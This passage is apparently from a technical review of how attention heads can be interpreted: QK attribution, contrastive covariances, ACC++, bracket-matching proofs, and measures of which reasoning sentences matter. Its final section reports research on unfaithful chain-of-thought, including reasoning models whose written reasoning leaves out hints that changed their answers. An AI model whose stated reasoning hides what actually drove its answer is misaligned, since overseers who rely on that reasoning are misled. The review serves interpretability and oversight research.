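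| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

### A multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". Researchers already knew that information had moved from the "B" in the list to the end of the prompt, but not why the model had attended to option B.

In the heads responsible, a key-side feature for "correct answer" interacted with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacted with the query's bias, which is always present. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to choose one. Their OV circuits copy the answer's label.

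To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "correct answer" feature on the key side. In one version they reduced it at option B, and in two others they also added it at option A or option C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

This explanation does not cover how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the feature further because the unexplained parts of the vectors, e and e′ above, obscured the connections between positions.

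In another of their examples, the same link in a pattern can have opposite meanings. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. For both questions, some heads attend from the colour to "banana", but concordance heads do so when the two fit together and discordance heads do so when they don't. Pairing banana with yellow raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and pairing it with red has the reverse effect.

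In the prompt about yellow, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

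### What the multiple-choice head does elsewhere

Luger and colleagues examined one of the answer-selecting heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. Principal component analysis didn't help either, because it showed no clusters in the head's queries, keys or outputs.

QK attribution suggested that the head had a broader role. In a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, the head also matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a sign that the model was about to produce such content, and then copied that content. However, the features differed in each example. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

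Luger and colleagues multiplied these features by the head's key matrix to see what they have in common. Features that were almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream were close to it after the multiplication, and these features also marked relevant content. For the line-length head's years behaviour, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selecting head has one general function, but they are unsure because they looked at only a few examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. The name "multiple-choice head" would have been correct for the prompt that led them to the head, but misleading almost everywhere else.

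### The limits of QK attribution

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of every other position. In the table above, the "year" feature contributes the most to B's score, but it adds 4 to all three scores, so removing it would leave the weights unchanged. Conversely, the head that picks out foreign cities does so because the other cities have low scores, which an attribution of the foreign city's score alone would miss. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they still have to search for the important negative ones by hand.

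The autoencoder's errors also affect the method. If the autoencoder has no feature for a property that a head uses, that property ends up in the error terms or spread over other features. Rotary position encodings cause another problem, because the distance information they add to the score isn't in the residual stream.

A single head may even be the wrong thing to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced an attention layer with a trained substitute in which each feature could use a combination of heads to move between positions. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. This suggests that some functions are spread over several heads, although they describe the work as preliminary.

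### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do without a feature dictionary in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They choose a property in advance and collect query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that don't. For each group, they average qᵀk, the table of products of every query entry with every key entry, and then subtract one average from the other.

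Suppose queries and keys each have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. The product of the first entries is 1 when the query and key match in category and −1 when they don't, while all other products average 0 in both cases. Subtracting the mismatched average from the matching average for each product gives a table with 2 in the first cell and 0 everywhere else, so the head compares category along a single direction.

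In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied this to heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up one direction. They also studied nine heads that match objects with their boxes in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z". Two of the methods Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described for keeping facts apart appeared in separate groups of directions. Matching by position in the list used two or three directions, and matching by the object's name used nine or ten.

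Lee and colleagues tested these directions by swapping the corresponding parts of two keys. For the boxes, swapping both groups of directions moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. For the categories, the swap also worked much better than a random swap, but some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must use other information too. These tests measured only attention, so they don't show how much the model's answers depend on that attention.

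The method finds only properties that researchers think to look for. In small heads trained on an artificial task, it recovered the right number of directions for two properties as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the properties had to share directions, the method could not separate them.

### Tracing a weight back to its sources

ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, starts from an attention weight and looks for the earlier parts of the model that caused it. It splits W_Q W_Kᵀ into pairs of directions, uₖ for the query side and vₖ for the key side, each with a strength σₖ:

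score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ) / √d

A candidate signal is what one earlier head or feed-forward layer writes to the residual stream along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most important signals one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the main experiments, this threshold was 2.5 times the weight a position would get if the head attended evenly.

An earlier version of the method, by Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, compared a token's score with the average score of the other tokens. This can miss a strong competitor. If a token scores 8, one other token scores 9 and 98 others score 0, the first token is 7.9 above the average but gets only 27% of the weight. ACC++ uses the softmax weight instead. A small increase in a signal changes the weight A on a position in proportion to

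A × (c − c̄)

where c is the signal's contribution to that position's score and c̄ is the attention-weighted average of its contributions to all positions. ACC++ averages this effect while it scales the scores up from zero to their actual values. A signal that adds 4 to every score, like the "year" feature in the earlier example, gets an importance of zero.

For prompts like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, the change also shrank the traced part of Gemma-2 2B from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Removing the signals reduced performance on this task far more than removing random ones did. But the method selects signals whose removal weakens the attention, so it doesn't show whether those signals alone would produce it.

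A head can produce the same attention pattern in different ways. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 attends from the final "to" to the name of the person who should receive the object, whether that name comes first or second. When the name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the head matches this mark. When the name comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

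A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and another test checked whether they fit the signals' strongest examples better than random text. The descriptions passed 63% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Three models that also differ in design are too few to show that size is the reason. A description can also pass without being complete. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

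The method assumes that the pairs of directions correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. It reports that in a toy model, a few directions account for a head's attention only when the relevant features are present. It also reports that in heads from a Pythia model, attention generally became concentrated in fewer directions during training. The evidence is indirect because the directions must be perpendicular to each other, while a model's features don't have to be.

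| Method | What researchers must supply | What it finds | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | a trained feature dictionary | pairs of features behind a score | changed features in queries or keys and checked attention and answers |
| Contrastive covariances | examples that match or don't match on a chosen property | directions used to compare that property | swapped parts of keys and checked attention, with random directions as a control |
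| ACC++ | a threshold | earlier components and directions behind a weight | removed signals and checked attention and task performance, with random signals as a control |

### Bracket matching with almost any pattern

All these methods rely on a head's attention pattern being related to the task. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the nested brackets described earlier to show that it need not be. After `( [ ( )`, a head with an easily readable pattern would attend to `[`, the last bracket still open, but a head that attends evenly to all four symbols can also work.

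Suppose each opening bracket has a value vector that depends on its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket has the negative of that vector. When the head averages the vectors, those for the inner `(` and `)` cancel, leaving only the vectors for a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2. The feed-forward layers can use this result to determine that the next closing bracket must be `]`. All the information is in the values, and the attention pattern would be just as even for any other sequence.

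Wen and colleagues prove that cancellation of this kind is what matters in two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. The argument works by inserting more and more matched pairs into a sequence. Let v be the second attention layer's output for the original sequence, and let u and w be the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner, all before softmax divides by its total. After n extra pairs, the output is

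v + n (u + w)

The model then normalises this vector, which keeps its direction but not its length. If u + w isn't zero, the direction depends less and less on v as n grows. But v contains the type of the last open bracket, so the model would eventually lose the information it needs. A model that works at every length must therefore have u + w = 0.

Balance requires the ratio between the weights on an opening bracket and its partner to be the same wherever the head attends from. The head can still divide its weight between different pairs in many ways, so very different patterns are possible. The proof that balance is also sufficient uses a six-layer feed-forward network after the attention, and that network does part of the computation. Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any given weight matrix, two models can share it and still compute different things, at least among models made by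 deleting weights from a large random one.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting closing brackets, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. Models forced to attend evenly were more than 99% accurate.

They also compared models trained from 40 random starting points by adding up the squared differences between two models' attention weights on a sequence of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The comparison with random patterns may overstate how different the models are, because a single row adds 2 to the total if two models put all their weight in that row on different tokens. The average fell to 0.24 when the models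 all received the same information from a fixed first layer, which supplied only type and depth.

Similar accuracy on short sequences also doesn't mean the models learned the same computation. They did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate. When training also rewarded models for giving the same predictions with or without matched brackets before a sequence, they violated the condition less and were more accurate on long sequences. The attention pattern alone isn't enough to measure these violations, because they also depend on the values.

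## Can attention show which earlier steps a model's written reasoning relied on?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often in a hundred sentences or more. Each new token can attend to everything written so far, so attention from later sentences to earlier ones can suggest which steps the model used, though large weights can mislead, as they did in the classifiers of 2019. With written reasoning, unlike with those classifiers, a researcher can also test whether the model relied on a sentence by changing it and letting the model continue from there.

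In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared attention with tests of this kind. They used one right and one wrong solution to each of ten hard maths problems, all generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. One problem asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first arrives at 20. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal. This gives 419,430, which needs only 19 bits. The model then identifies the conflict, checks its arithmetic and works out that the 20 bits included a leading zero.

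### Heads that converge on a few sentences

For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then computed how much attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four sentences away. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call the second kind receiver heads and identify them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

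Heads that were selective on half of the problems tended to be selective on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 most selective heads, called receiver heads, also favoured similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads reached 0.45, however, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. The receiver heads attended most to sentences in which the model makes a plan, expresses doubt or checks its work, and least to calculations.

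To test whether these heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues ablated them while the model solved 32 problems. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads ablated, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the difference at 512 heads is statistically significant (p = 0.02). It suggests that receiver heads contribute more to correct answers than other heads do, but it doesn't show that they do so by attending to those particular sentences.

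A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. Attention from sentence 100 may be split among ten prominent earlier sentences, while attention from sentence 20 is split between only two. But a late sentence is closer to all the sentences that can attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidate their results, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences. It is also unclear whether training for reasoning produces this selectivity. Receiver heads in the Qwen reasoning model gave the most attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as those in its base model did, but a smaller Llama model showed no such difference.

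### Blocking and resampling a sentence

Attention blocking prevents all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, in every layer and head, while the written text stays the same. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities in each later sentence. In the example, blocking the sentence that first expresses doubt about the 20 bits strongly changed the probabilities in the sentence that gives 19. Blocking the sentence that arrives at 419,430 changed the probabilities in the later sentences that recheck this number.

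Resampling lets the text change as well. The researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. They counted only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a)), with the sum running over all answers a

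Here p(a) is the share of answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is its share with the sentence. If the sentence raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 90%, and every wrong answer is the same one, the sentence's importance is 0.75.

Sentence 13, which proposes the decimal conversion, had the highest importance in the example. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place. Only the two that set out to convert the whole number led to the right answer.

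By this measure, sentences that planned or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, calculations shifted the answers most. Resampling a line of arithmetic changes little, even though the answer depends on it, because a model that has decided to convert 66666 to decimal will usually carry out the same calculation again.

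### How well the measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the measures by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

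Attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 solutions, and blocking did in 19, so the agreement is probably real. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocking and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure different kinds of influence. But at a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Part of the agreement between blocking and resampling may also come from distance, if neighbouring sentences influence each other more on both measures. Receiver-head attention is therefore a quick way to find sentences worth testing, but it is too weak a guide to replace the tests.

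### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over many heads gives the same say to heads that affect the output and heads that mostly attend to a sink. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how much to trust each head instead. Their method, AT2, gives a source s, such as an earlier sentence, the score

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source while the model writes the response, and θₕ is a trained number for that head.

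Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Plain averaging ranks B higher, by 0.40 to 0.35. If only the first head has much effect on the output, training might set θ to 1 for that head and 0.1 for the other, which would rank A higher, by 0.61 to 0.17. The trained values can therefore account for typical differences in what heads write to the residual stream, which attention weights don't measure.

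To train them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, blocking a new random selection of tokens each time. They adjusted θ so that the total score of the remaining tokens followed the probability the model gave to its original response. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

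AT2 was tested on answers based on documents and on the final responses of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which were traced back to the model's earlier thoughts. It consistently predicted the effects of blocking better than averaged attention did, and about as accurately as methods that run at least 32 ablations for every new response. Training on general examples worked about as well as training on the task itself, so the useful heads seem fairly stable across tasks.

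*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images, with image regions as the sources. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The first results column gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of blocking random sets of regions. The second gives the drop in the text's log probability when the five highest-scoring regions are blocked.

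| Method | Correlation with blocking | Drop for top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Attention with learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
| AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the layers | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because blocking more regions lowers both the sum of the remaining scores and the probability of the text. Averaged attention is therefore only slightly better than chance, while learned weights match a method that takes about a hundred times as long. Kang and colleagues trained the weights on examples with correct final answers, so it is less certain how well the weights work when the reasoning goes wrong.

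AT2 also scores each source separately, so it can't represent redundancy, such as two sentences that state the same number. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit. When a model assigns almost equal probability to "cat" and "dog", its heads probably attend to evidence for both, but the model writes only one.

A single pass can also miss indirect sources. In the binary-digits problem, the final answer might draw on the sentence that states 19 bits, which in turn draws on the decimal conversion. *Tokengeist* (2026) studies similar chains in conversations where a model also uses software tools. It traces a response to its sources, then traces those sources in turn. On the TauBench test, this raised the share of relevant sources found from about 20% with a single pass to 80–90%. That share doesn't measure how many irrelevant sources the longer search also finds.

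### What each test can establish

Cohen-Wang et al. and Kang et al. both trained and tested their methods against the effects of blocking. High accuracy therefore means that a method predicts these effects, including any side effects of the intervention.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | heads read from a sentence | what they read had little effect |
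| Blocking attention | the later text depended on access to the sentence | the model is in a state it never met in training |
| Removing the sentence | the later text is less likely without it | the remaining text no longer fits together |
| Activation patching | certain information at a position affected the result | the copied information contradicts the text around it |
| Resampling | writing the sentence changed where the reasoning led | a step can be used without changing the outcome |

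When blocking removes a sentence that had half of a head's attention, softmax doubles the weights on everything else. The head's output then changes both because some content is missing and because the rest has more weight. If the blocked text contains an attention sink, the disruption could be severe, as it was when Llama 2 lost access to its first tokens. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Blocking can also understate dependence. In the example, the model repeats 419,430 in the sentence after the one where it arrives at that number, so it could still use the repeated number when writing later sentences.

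AttriCoT, a method from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues' *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), deletes each sentence in turn, rather than changing attention directly, and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. The researchers tested it on four reasoning models by removing or altering the parts ranked as most important and measuring the effect on the model's output. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its rankings scored up to 15–30% better than those from Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method. This may partly reflect a closer fit to the test, because AttriCoT measures changes in the probability of the text as written, while the blocking method measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Deleting a sentence can also leave later ones referring to nothing, as would happen to the sentences doubting the 20 bits if the claim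 of 20 bits were removed.

Patching could test what information a sentence passes on. A researcher could change the decimal value in a copy of the solution from 419,430 to 619,430, which needs 20 bits instead of 19, and copy the vectors for the new number into the original run. If the model then gives 20 a higher probability than 19, those vectors carried the value it used. Earlier experiments followed numbers through short programs this way. In a long solution, the researcher would have to patch every mention of the number, and the surrounding arithmetic would still add up to 419,430. The model might react to this contradiction instead of using the new value.

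Resampling creates the fewest unusual states, because the model writes all the new text itself. It works less well for a sentence that the model almost always writes in some form, because few of the replacements will differ in meaning. Those few may be odd, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when there are fewer than about ten. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on what follows, so it can't show whether a later step used the sentence directly.

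None of these tests describes the computation inside the layers. A head that attends to "419,430" may help compare the number with a power of two, or just help copy it.

### Written steps and real grounds

A model can write a correct step and still not use it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in transformers with three layers of two heads. The models learned arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. A typical training example was

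2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

If we change the written 18 to 50, a model that uses the written step should answer 31, while one that works directly from the question should still answer 96. A head could attend to the written number in either case, so its attention weight alone would not distinguish the two.

When the training data contained few errors in the middle step, the models used that step. Above a certain error rate, they still wrote the step, but changing it hardly affected the answer. Relying less on the step made sense because the final answers in the training data were correct even when the step was wrong. The task has only one intermediate step, so the experiment shows how written reasoning can come to have little effect on the answer, but not how often this happens in large models.

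The written reasoning can also leave out something that did affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer suggested by someone else. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

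Keyword searches found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The difference may also arise because final answers are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

If a model attends to a hint that its written reasoning doesn't mention, that would be a reason to investigate, but a model also has to read a hint to reject it. Comparing answers with and without the hint, as Young did, gives better evidence that the hint influenced the answer. Blocking attention to the hint from one sentence at a time could then help locate where that influence entered the reasoning.
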